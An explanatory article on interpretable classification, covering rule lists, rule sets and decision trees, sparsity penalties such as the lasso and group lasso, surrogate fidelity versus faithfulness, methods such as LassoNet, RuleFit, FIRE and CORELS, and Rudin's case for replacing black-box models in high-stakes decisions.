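# Making classifiers interpretable with structured sparsity and global decision rules

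## Sparsity, decision rules and the measures used to judge them

Interpretable classification is a branch of machine learning that builds classifiers whose decisions a person can follow, or produces readable descriptions of classifiers that people can't follow directly. A classifier is a function that takes a record and returns one label from a fixed set. For example, a bank's classifier takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in a job (the record's features), and returns "approve" or "refuse". A learning algorithm builds this function by adjusting numbers, called weights, or by choosing tests, until the outputs mostly match the known labels of past records. The builders then check the classifier on records that were not used for learning.

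People wanted to see the reasons behind an output long before today's neural networks. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, discusses the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, which used explicit rules and could show which ones had led to a diagnosis. The field mostly lost that ability when it moved to neural networks and other learned models in the 1990s and 2000s.

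A classifier with five weights is easy to follow. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. A deep neural network repeats a similar operation many thousands of times, in layers, with a non-linear function between layers. According to Stan and colleagues, the result is hard to explain because what the network has learned is spread over many weights, and because the layers build on one another, so a small change in one place can interact with changes elsewhere. They add that a large network can rely on a correlation that predicts well but is meaningless. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

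A black box is a trained model whose computation a person cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that a model can be a black box because it is too large or because it is secret. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula private. A published neural network with a billion weights is a black box because of its size, even though anyone can download it.

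### One loan decision in three forms

A decision rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". Suppose a bank looks at only three facts: whether the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, whether the applicant's debts come to less than 40% of yearly income, and whether the applicant has held the same job for five years. Here is a policy written as a rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides:

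1. If the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts are below 40% of income, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has five years in the job, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The same policy as a rule set has no order. The bank approves if any of the rules applies, and refuses everybody else:

- Approve if there is no missed payment and debts are below 40% of income.
- Approve if there is no missed payment and the applicant has five years in the job.

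And as a decision tree, which a reader follows from the top question down to an answer (a leaf):

- Missed a payment?
  - Yes: refuse.
  - No: are debts below 40% of income?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: five years in the job?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight kinds of applicant, and all three versions give the same answer for each kind, but they have to be read differently. Line 2 of the list is false on its own, because low debts do not help an applicant who missed a payment. Each line of a list applies only to cases that no earlier line covers, which is easy to forget. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) gives a list for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Its first line gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, and its second gives third-class passengers 44%. The 44%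 applies only to women and children in third class, because the first line already covers adult men.

Each rule in a rule set applies independently of the others, so the condition about missed payments has to be repeated. Two rules can apply to the same person, which is harmless here because both lead to approval. But if the rules in an unordered set predict different classes, two rules may contradict each other on one input, while no rule applies to another. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) note both problems in *No silver bullet* and knew of no method that guarantees against both. Writing rules for only one class, with the other as the default, avoids both problems.

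One real rule set is the winning entry in a 2018 explainability contest held by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes the contest data as covering around 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes, with a label for whether each fell 90 days or more behind on repayment. The winning model, which *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) prints in full, has only two rules. The first picks out people with at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 70 (higher is better) and card balances of at most 63% of their credit limit. The second picks out people with at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 76 and card balances of at most 78% of their limit.

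A tree has no overlaps or gaps, since every applicant ends at exactly one leaf, but its paths can mislead by including tests that don't affect the decision. Consider an applicant with no missed payment, high debts and five years in the job. The path to "approve" includes the question about debts, but high debts were not part of the reason, because the bank would also have approved the applicant with low debts. The second rule of the rule set above contains exactly the two conditions that matter. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that a path may contain any number of such unnecessary tests, and they conclude that even small "interpretable" models need some computation to produce a reason without them.

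According to *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), any tree of depth L can be converted to a set of at most 2^(L−1) rules, but a tree of limited depth cannot express every rule set. For example, "approve if the applicant has low debts and a long-held job, or owns a house and has savings" is two short rules, but a tree for it needs four levels and must test for the house and the savings in two separate places.

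### Sparsity

A model is sparse when it uses few non-zero weights, features, connections or rules. The natural measure for weights is the number that are non-zero, called the L0 norm and written ‖w‖₀. For example, the weights (0.8, 0, −0.3, 0, 0) have an L0 norm of 2. In a model that adds up weighted features, a feature with weight zero cannot affect the output, so a reader can ignore it.

The count is awkward to minimise, because the algorithm has to choose which weights to keep, and 30 features already allow more than a billion subsets. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty. Instead of limiting the count, the builder minimises

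error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where d is the number of weights and λ sets how much the builder cares about sparsity. For the five weights above, the sum in brackets is 1.1. The penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, and so the weak ones end at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights loses its pull near zero and tends to leave many tiny weights behind. The L1 penalty has a cost of its own, since it also shrinks the weights that survive.

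Structured sparsity penalizes parameters in groups, so that all the parameters for a feature, interaction, unit or rule drop out together. For example, if a bank's classifier uses twelve weights to represent occupation, a group penalty removes all twelve or none. A plain L1 penalty might remove only seven, and the bank would still have to ask for the applicant's occupation.

Builders can also limit the number of non-zero weights directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models) on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

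A low count of non-zero weights does not guarantee that a reader can interpret the ones that remain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, had a language model write a short description of the places in a text where the change mattered, and checked the description against new text. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the descriptions held up for 9.6% of the sparse model's non-zero weights and 1.5% of the dense model's.

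### Explaining one decision or all of them

A global explanation is one description meant to hold for all inputs, while a local explanation covers a single prediction. The whole loan list is a global explanation, and a clerk who tells one applicant "we refused you because of the missed payment" gives a local one. A readable model can itself provide either kind, but someone has to construct the explanation for a black box. The common tool is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate another model's predictions. An analyst runs the black box on many records and trains the surrogate on its outputs instead of the true labels.

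Surrogates can also be local. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) seeks to improve LIME, which generates artificial records close to one applicant and fits the surrogate only to those, so the surrogate's score applies only to similar records. A surrogate that scores well there may be useless for another applicant. However, *ExplainReduce* (2025) builds a global explanation from a small selection of local surrogates.

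### Scoring 100 loan applications

Suppose a bank has 100 past applications for which it knows the right answer. It runs them through its black box and through a rule list that an analyst has fitted as a surrogate.

| | Rule list right | Rule list wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Black box wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a prediction matches the true label. The black box has an accuracy of 90% and the rule list 88%. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate's prediction matches that of the model it describes. The two models agree on the 86 cases that both get right. They also agree on the 8 that both get wrong, because with only two possible answers two wrong predictions must be the same one. Fidelity is therefore 94%. (With three or more classes, two models can both be wrong and still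 disagree.)

The 8 shared errors raise the list's fidelity but lower its accuracy. An analyst who wants to know what the black box does needs a surrogate that reproduces its mistakes too. A surrogate that matched the black box on every case, including its ten mistakes, would score 100% on fidelity and 90% on accuracy. Each score limits how high or low the other can be, but neither can replace the other. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers rather than classes and found surrogates that matched the network closely but in several cases predicted the real outcomes worse than a simple linear model trained directly on the data.

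A useless surrogate can also have high overall fidelity. If a black box approves 94% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 94% fidelity but gives no information about why anyone is refused. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that some researchers compute fidelity separately for each class. In this example, that gives 100% for approvals and 0% for refusals.

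Complexity is the size of an explanation, and there is no single way to measure it. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers use the number of non-zero weights for linear models, depth for trees, and the number of conditions for rules. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) count one for each rule plus one for each condition in it. By this measure, the loan rule set has a complexity of 6 and the winning FICO entry 8. The loan tree's depth of 3 is not comparable with the rule set's 6, as Dash and colleagues warn, because the two numbers measure different things.

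Lists and trees can also be judged by their average path length, the mean number of conditions a reader checks per case. If 20 of the 100 applicants missed a payment, 50 of the others have low debts and the remaining 30 go on to the question about the job, the average is (20 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 30 × 3) / 100, or 2.1 conditions.

Comparisons need to report complexity separately because the other scores do not reveal it. On the FICO data, Lawless and colleagues report the same accuracy, 70.9%, for a rule learner whose models averaged 4.8 rules and conditions and for a standard decision-tree learner whose models averaged 155. The figure for the trees relies on a rough conversion of leaves into rules, but the roughly thirtyfold gap would still be large even if that conversion were quite inaccurate. Some methods explicitly penalize size. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019), which fits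 a rule set to a trained classifier, by default adds another rule only if it increases agreement with the classifier by at least one percentage point.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity compares only outputs, so high fidelity does not establish faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. For example, the bank's black box might rely on income while the rule list tests the applicant's postcode. In a town where poorer people live in a few districts, the two could easily agree on 94 applications out of 100. But if the postcode on one form changed and the income did not, the list's prediction might change while the black box's stayed the same. An applicant who relied on the list would then be wrong about what to change.

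Rudin gives a more serious example, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. The model may not use race explicitly, but both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore approximate the model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model itself uses race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a related gap between language models on four classification benchmarks, where models with similar predictions could differ sharply in which parts of the input caused them.

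Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* uses "faithfulness" for the plain rate of agreement, which is fidelity in the sense above, while *ExplainReduce* defines fidelity as an error, so lower values are better. It is worth checking what a paper computed before comparing its numbers with those from other papers.

Researchers take three positions on what to do about a black box. Rudin favors training a sparse or rule-based model instead, at least for high-stakes decisions. Others keep the black box and extract rules from it, as *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* does. A third group trains the neural network itself so that a small tree or circuit describes it. A circuit is a small subnetwork said to carry out one task inside a larger network. Gao and colleagues take this third approach, as does *Learning Accurate and Interpretable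 Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a network whose first-layer units each turn into an if-then rule. The three groups disagree about whether sparsity reduces accuracy, how closely a short set of rules can match a large model, whether matching a model's outputs shows how it decides, and whether people understand the result.

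## Penalties that make a model sparse in a chosen structure

People read a model in units such as features, curves and rules. Structured sparsity lets the builder treat any of these units as a group, and the choice of groups determines which parts of the model a reader can ignore.

### The group lasso

Statisticians call a linear model with an L1 penalty a lasso. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed a version for groups, the group lasso, from a proposal that Bakin had made in 1999. It minimises

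error + λ(√p₁ ‖w₁‖ + √p₂ ‖w₂‖ + … + √p_G ‖w_G‖),

where w_g now stands for all the weights in group g, and p_g is how many there are. The Euclidean norm ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the group (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. If every group contains a single weight, the formula is the L1 penalty again.

The algorithm fits one group at a time. It holds the other groups fixed, works out the weights s that this group would have without the penalty, and replaces them with

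max(0, 1 − t/‖s‖) × s, where the threshold t is λ√p_g.

Suppose the threshold is 2. The group (3, 4) has norm 5, so the multiplier is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and the new weights are (1.8, 2.4). The group (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1, which makes 1 − 2/1 negative, so the multiplier is set to 0 and both weights become 0. The algorithm repeats these updates across the groups until the weights stop changing.

The factor √p keeps a large group from staying in the model just because it has many weights. Twelve weights of 0.5 have a norm of about 1.73, which is √12 times the norm of a single weight of 0.5. The threshold for the group of twelve is also √12 times as high, so a group of equal weights drops out at the same λ regardless of its size.

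The corresponding update for L1 is soft-thresholding, which the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents alongside the group update. It moves every weight towards zero by the threshold and sets any weight smaller than the threshold to zero. With a threshold of 2, (3, 4) becomes (1, 2). The difference between the two updates matters more for an uneven group such as (4, 1), where soft-thresholding gives (2, 0) and the group update gives roughly (2.06, 0.51). If both weights belong to one feature, L1 has removed only one of them.

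Yuan and Lin also criticized L1 because the features it keeps can depend on how a categorical feature, such as occupation, is coded as numbers, even when the codings are equivalent. The group lasso selects the same features under all the codings they considered. They also found that L1 often keeps more features than necessary, because it selects each column of numbers based on that column's individual strength.

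Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, point out that the short update formula is exact only if the columns in a group are uncorrelated and on the same scale. For columns that represent a category, this requires every category to have the same number of records. Transforming the columns to meet this condition generally changes the problem being solved, so they give a slower algorithm for the general case. Alternatively, one can take an ordinary gradient step on the error and then apply the shrinking formula to the result. *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) lists the L1 and group formulas for use in methods of this kind.

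A group that is not set to zero keeps all its weights, which may be more than the reader wants. Friedman and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty to the group penalty to form the sparse group lasso. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), a review, notes that the combined update is soft-thresholding followed by the group update. With an individual threshold of 1 and a group threshold of 2, the group (4, 1) first becomes (3, 0) and then (1, 0).

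### Curves and interactions

An additive model predicts by adding up one curve per feature, for example a curve for age and another for income. A reader can plot each curve to see how that feature affects the prediction at every value. Each curve is usually a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as age, age² and age³, whose three weights form a natural group. Yuan and Lin give such models as one of the main uses of the group lasso, which can remove a whole curve by setting all its weights to zero. An L1 penalty might remove only the weight on age², which would leave a curve that is no easier to read.

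An additive model cannot express an effect that depends on a combination of features. Suppose high debts are a bad sign only for applicants who have just changed jobs. To capture this, the builder adds an interaction, a term that multiplies two features. Thirty features have 435 possible pairs, so the interactions soon outnumber the single-feature terms.

Hierarchical penalties allow an interaction between two features only if one or both features also have non-zero weights of their own (main effects). *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) distinguishes strong hierarchy, which requires both main effects, from weak hierarchy, which requires at least one.

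The usual argument for strong hierarchy is that whether a main effect is zero can depend on where a feature's scale starts. Suppose a model contains the product of income and years since the applicant's eighteenth birthday, and no main effects. Written in terms of age, the same product is income × age − 18 × income, so income now has a main effect even though the predictions are identical. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* credits the statistician David Cox with another argument, that features with large main effects are more likely to have interactions that matter.

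Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, build the requirement into the lasso with one constraint per feature. They write the main effect of feature j as the difference β_j⁺ − β_j⁻ of two non-negative numbers and require that

|θ_j1| + |θ_j2| + … + |θ_jd| ≤ β_j⁺ + β_j⁻,

where θ_jk is the part of the weight on the interaction of features j and k that counts towards feature j's limit, while θ_kj counts towards feature k's. *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (2013) explains the right-hand side as a budget for interactions. The penalty makes the budget costly, and an interaction can enter the model only if at least one of its two features has a budget for it. This gives weak hierarchy, and a modified version gives the strong form.

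Strong hierarchy can reduce the number of features a model uses even when the number of non-zero weights stays the same. Six non-zero weights could be six interactions among twelve different features. Under strong hierarchy, they could be three main effects and the three interactions among those same features, so only three features have to be collected for a prediction instead of twelve. *Are we far from correctly inferring gene interaction networks with Lasso?* (2015) summarizes a comparison in which the hierarchical and plain versions had equally many non-zero weights, but the hierarchical version always used fewer variables to make a prediction.

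The method becomes too slow with many features, and *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* puts the practical limit of the 2012 version at about 1,000 variables. Hierarchy can also be the wrong assumption. If two switches control one lamp, you can't tell whether the lamp is on from the position of just one switch. A hierarchical model must either give a main effect to a switch that has none or leave out the interaction between the switches, which is the only term that matters.

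### Removing inputs from a neural network

In a neural network, each input feature has one weight for every unit in the first layer. If all those weights are zero, the feature cannot affect the output. A group lasso that treats each feature's weights as one group therefore removes whole features from the network.

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, get the same result with a constraint that resembles the interaction budget. They add a direct connection from each input to the output, so that the model is

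θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x),

where g is an ordinary network. They put an L1 penalty on the direct weights θ and require every first-layer weight that leaves input j to be at most M|θ_j| in size. With their default of M = 10 and a direct weight of 0.05, no weight leaving that input can exceed 0.5. When the direct weight reaches zero, the input is cut off from the whole network. Setting M to 0 leaves a plain lasso, and a very large M leaves an unrestricted network.

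Training starts with the full network and raises the penalty strength λ in small steps, continuing each time from the previous weights. This produces a series of networks that use fewer and fewer features. Networks trained in the opposite direction, from sparse to full, did worse on new data, although Lemhadri and colleagues had expected to train that way, as people do with the ordinary lasso.

The LassoNet paper tested its method on six datasets with between 77 and 784 features, selecting 50 features from each and training a new network on them. Accuracy was lower than with all the features, by 0.4 percentage points on smartphone sensor data, 6.8 points on recordings of spoken letters, and amounts in between on the other four datasets. LassoNet tied with or beat the three other selection methods on all six.

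This gives the reader a list of the inputs that matter, which is useful when measurements are expensive. On a dataset of protein levels in mice, about 35 of the 77 proteins were enough for the best accuracy. But the network still combines those 35 proteins in a way that nobody can follow. The list is also of little use for photographs, as Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge, because the same pixel may show a nose in one picture and a wall in the next. They suggest selecting among the features that a network has learned instead of among pixels.

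### A sparse final layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, do this at the last layer. Many deep classifiers consist of a long stack of layers that turns an image into a few thousand numbers, the deep features, followed by one linear layer that adds up weighted deep features to score each class. For an image network called ResNet-50, there are 2,048 deep features. Wong and colleagues leave the stack untouched and fit a new final layer with the elastic net penalty,

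λ[α(|β₁| + … + |β_d|) + (1 − α)(β₁² + … + β_d²)/2],

which mixes L1 with the penalty on squared weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 20 deep features per class were enough for an accurate final layer.

They then tested whether the largest weights give a fair picture of the layer. They limited each layer to its ten highest-weighted features per class, and afterwards to all the others:

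| Final layer | Accuracy with all features | Ten highest-weighted only | All the others only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

Looking only at the top ten weights of the dense layer misses much of what it uses to classify, since the remaining features can classify almost as well without them. The sparse layer's classifications depend mostly on its top ten. Sparsity lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 77.4% on photographs of ten kinds of places, but raised it from 72.7% to 77.1% on detecting insults in online comments.

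The most convincing evidence that the sparse layer is useful comes from a model that flags toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that the model treated the names of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and had trained a second version to remove this bias. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse final layers to both and looked up which words activated the selected features. In the original model, identity words made up 27% of the words for features that detect toxicity. In the "debiased" model, they instead made up 43% of the words for features that detect harmless comments.

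To check this reading, they added the word "christianity" to comments that the debiased model had correctly classified as toxic. One score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the comment was now classified as harmless. The three comments they print all started at 0.51 or 0.52, where a small change in score can change the label, but all three scores moved in the direction expected from the sparse layer. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers extend sparsity from the final layer to the whole network.

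### Selecting rules from trees

The same penalties can select rules. A rule is either true or false of a record, so it can be used as a feature with the value 1 or 0. Each rule gets a weight, and the L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which removes those rules from the model. Finding candidate rules is difficult because there are far too many combinations of conditions to try them all.

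RuleFit, the method of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, takes them from decision trees:

1. Grow several hundred small trees, each on a different random part of the data.
2. Turn every node except the top one into a rule, by joining the conditions on the path that leads to it. A tree with six leaves gives ten rules.
3. Fit a weighted sum of all the rules with an L1 penalty, and discard the rules whose weight is zero.

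One example rule covers people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home and are single or living unmarried with a partner. If a person fits the rule, the odds that they go to bars and night clubs go up.

The result differs from the rule lists and rule sets described earlier because no single rule decides the outcome. Suppose a bank's model starts at −0.2, adds 0.9 for "no missed payment and low debts", adds 0.4 for "five years in the job", subtracts 1.1 for "missed payment", and approves if the total is above zero. An applicant with a missed payment and a long-held job scores −0.2 + 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.9, and the bank refuses. The job rule applies to this applicant and counts in their favour, but the missed payment outweighs it, so a reader has to consider the whole sum to understand the decision.

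Friedman and Popescu also include the original features as linear terms, since it takes many rules to approximate a straight line. They leave the rules unscaled to discourage those that apply to only a few records. A rule that is true of only 1% of records needs a large weight to have much overall influence, so it incurs a larger penalty.

On 100 simulated classification problems, RuleFit was slightly more accurate on average than the best tree ensembles (models that combine the predictions of many trees). Fokkema (2017), in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, tested a later implementation on four benchmark datasets and found that its accuracy was close to that of random forests, a popular kind of tree ensemble, while it used fewer variables. But the models in the simulations were long, because Friedman and Popescu's 500 trees produced 5,000 rules and the L1 penalty kept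 about a tenth of them, leaving roughly 500 to read.

If the analyst raises λ until ten rules remain, the predictions get much worse. Liu and Mazumder (2023), in *FIRE*, trace this to the way trees produce rules. Hundreds of shallow trees fit to the same data produce many near-copies of the same rule, and L1 is bad at choosing among them. If two rules are true of exactly the same records, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty as a weight of 0.5 on each, so the penalty gives the algorithm no reason to drop one. L1 also shrinks the weights of the good rules it keeps.

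FIRE replaces L1 with a penalty that levels off. For a weight w it is

λ|w| − w²/(2γ) while |w| is at most γλ, and a constant γλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty pulls small weights towards zero at nearly full strength but doesn't pull on large weights. With λ = 1 and γ = 1.1, the penalty is about 0.55 for a single weight of 1 and about 0.77 for two weights of 0.5, so keeping one copy and dropping the other now gives a lower penalty.

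A further penalty adds structure to the selection by summing the absolute differences between the weights of adjacent leaves in each tree. Leaf weights of (0, 0, 2, 2) give a penalty of 2 and weights of (0, 2, 0, 2) give 6, although both keep two rules. Adjacent leaves tend to share most of their conditions, so the penalty favours rules that a person can read together. In an example with house prices, four rules selected this way shared three conditions, while four scattered rules required a reader to go through seven.

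Liu and Mazumder tried this on data from the US Census Bureau, which wants to know why some neighbourhoods return fewer forms. The task is to predict a response rate, so the error is a mean squared error instead of a share of wrong classes. They grew a random forest of 500 trees, with at most eight leaves each, and selected rules from it:

| Model | Rules | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full random forest | up to 4,000 | 8.64% |
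| FIRE, weak grouping | 10 | 8.64% |
| FIRE, strong grouping | 10 | 9.44% |
| RuleFit | 11 | 12.42% |

Ten rules matched the whole forest's error. With strong grouping the error was a little higher, but the reader had only 13 conditions to check, compared with 33 for RuleFit. This is one dataset, chosen to showcase FIRE. In a broader test on 25 datasets, with fewer than 15 rules allowed, FIRE also did better, with a median reduction in test error of 46% against RuleFit and 18% against SIRUS, a method designed to select stable rules. A practical drawback, according to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), is that FIRE offers no direct control over the number of rules. An analyst who wants exactly ten has to adjust λ until FIRE returns ten.

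### Correlated features and meaningless ones

Near-copies are a problem for any sparse model because real features overlap. If income and rent rise and fall together, a sparse classifier may keep income when a bank trains it on last year's applicants and rent when the bank trains it on this year's, with almost the same accuracy. According to the lecture slides *Sparse methods for machine learning*, the lasso reliably finds the right features only if the relevant ones have low correlations with the irrelevant ones. Grouping helps when the builder knows in advance which features belong together, but training on different data can still change which of two correlated groups the model keeps.

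A sparse model can leave out relevant features, and the features it keeps may not be causes. Friedman and Popescu also warn that a feature with no influence of its own can become useful to the model if it is correlated with an important feature that has been left out. LassoNet does not measure the statistical significance of the features it selects, and Lemhadri and colleagues recommend checking them with separate tests or expert knowledge.

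Making an explanation as small as possible can remove the information that distinguishes one model from another. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that classify graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules) by first selecting a small part of the graph and then classifying that part. It proves that, under idealized conditions, the usual sparsity penalties make such a network select the smallest part that still gets the same label. Suppose one classifier labels a graph positive if it has any edge, and another does so only if every node has an edge. For any graph that both label positive, a single edge with its two end nodes is enough to get that label from either classifier, so their explanations are identical and a reader can't tell which rule was used.

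Finally, using few weights does little to make a classifier interpretable if nobody knows what the features mean. Wong and colleagues used pictures to show what each deep feature responds to, but they note that these pictures are often hard to interpret for standard image networks. The main part of their paper therefore shows features from networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image, which tend to learn features that people recognize. On ImageNet, such a network reached 61.2% accuracy with a dense final layer, compared with 74.0% for the standard one. Making the final layer sparse lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in either network, while switching to the network with more recognizable features lowered it by 12 to 13 points.

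## Learning short rule lists, rule sets and trees in place of a black box

A network with fewer inputs or a sparse final layer still contains layers that nobody can follow. Rudin argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, builders should not use such a network when a readable model predicts as well. She claims that readable models often do, and that surrogates, the simpler models used to explain a black box, are wrong for some inputs and can rely on different features from the model they describe.

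### The case for replacing the black box

A surrogate that matched its black box on every possible input could replace it, so a surrogate that people keep alongside a black box must disagree with it somewhere. At 90% fidelity, it misdescribes one prediction in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. That goes a little too far, because a bank can run both models on an applicant and see whether they agree. But when they disagree, the bank has no explanation to give that applicant.

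A surrogate may use different features from the black box even when their predictions agree, as in the earlier example of a surrogate with a rule about race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this conclusion was unjustified because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model cannot follow a curved effect of age, so it may use race to make up the difference. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

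Rudin's claim that readable models predict as well as black boxes applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, debts and past offences. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and building better features brought larger gains, and the most accurate models at the end were sparse. She also argues that a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, so at least one is likely to be simple.

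This third claim matters most for her conclusion. A hospital loses nothing by switching to a readable model that is just as accurate, but if a black box detected far more tumours than any readable model, the hospital might reasonably use it without a good explanation, however misleading surrogates are.

Rudin adds two practical arguments against black boxes. First, input errors are hard to notice. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant has little chance of noticing. Second, judges have to combine a score with facts that it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know that.

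She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals depend on someone being able to find the best interpretable model.

### CORELS and the search for the best rule list

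Most algorithms for lists and trees are greedy. They pick the condition that helps most at each step and never reconsider earlier choices. According to Rudin, the result may contain 200 conditions where five would have been enough. If a greedy list predicts badly, its builder can't tell whether every short list would do badly or the algorithm just missed a good one.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm, CORELS, that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. CORELS minimises

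share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the records. The final "otherwise" line doesn't count as a rule. The search, known as branch and bound, works like this:

1. Collect candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male".
2. Start from an empty list and extend it by one candidate at a time. Each rule predicts the majority label of the records it covers.
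3. For each partial list, add up the errors that its rules already make and λ times the number of rules. This sum is a lower bound on the score of every list that begins this way.
4. If the bound is no better than the score of the best complete list so far, discard the partial list and everything that begins with it. Otherwise, keep it for further extension.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to extend.

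Suppose a bank has 1,000 past applications, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and 120 errors. Its score is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The search then reaches a partial list whose two rules cover 400 applicants and misclassify 140 of them, so its lower bound is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. Later rules cannot correct those 140 errors, because the first rule that applies to an applicant determines the prediction. Even if later rules classified the other 600 applicants perfectly, the score could not fall below 0.16. The search can therefore discard the partial list. With 122 candidate conditions, this eliminates about 1.7 million five-rule lists without evaluating them.

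Angelino and colleagues use several other bounds. Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the better order. Some errors are unavoidable. If ten people have identical features and four of them were arrested again, any list makes at least four errors on those ten, and CORELS can count these errors before choosing a rule for them.

These shortcuts make the search practical. In a re-arrest dataset, 122 candidates allow about 25 billion lists of exactly five rules, but CORELS computed bounds for only about 26 million partial lists. It found the best list in about a second and finished proving it was the best in about a minute. Without the bound for people with identical features, it ran out of memory after more than two hours, before finishing.

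A smaller λ allows longer lists and makes the search much harder. Angelino and colleagues measured this on records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a person whom officers frisked or searched had a weapon. There were 46 candidate conditions:

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
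| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

Most of the time goes into proving that a list is the best one. Someone who stops early may well have found it already, but cannot be sure.

### The recidivism list

The best-known result of CORELS is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten times, each time testing on a different part. This list is representative of seven of the ten runs:

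1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

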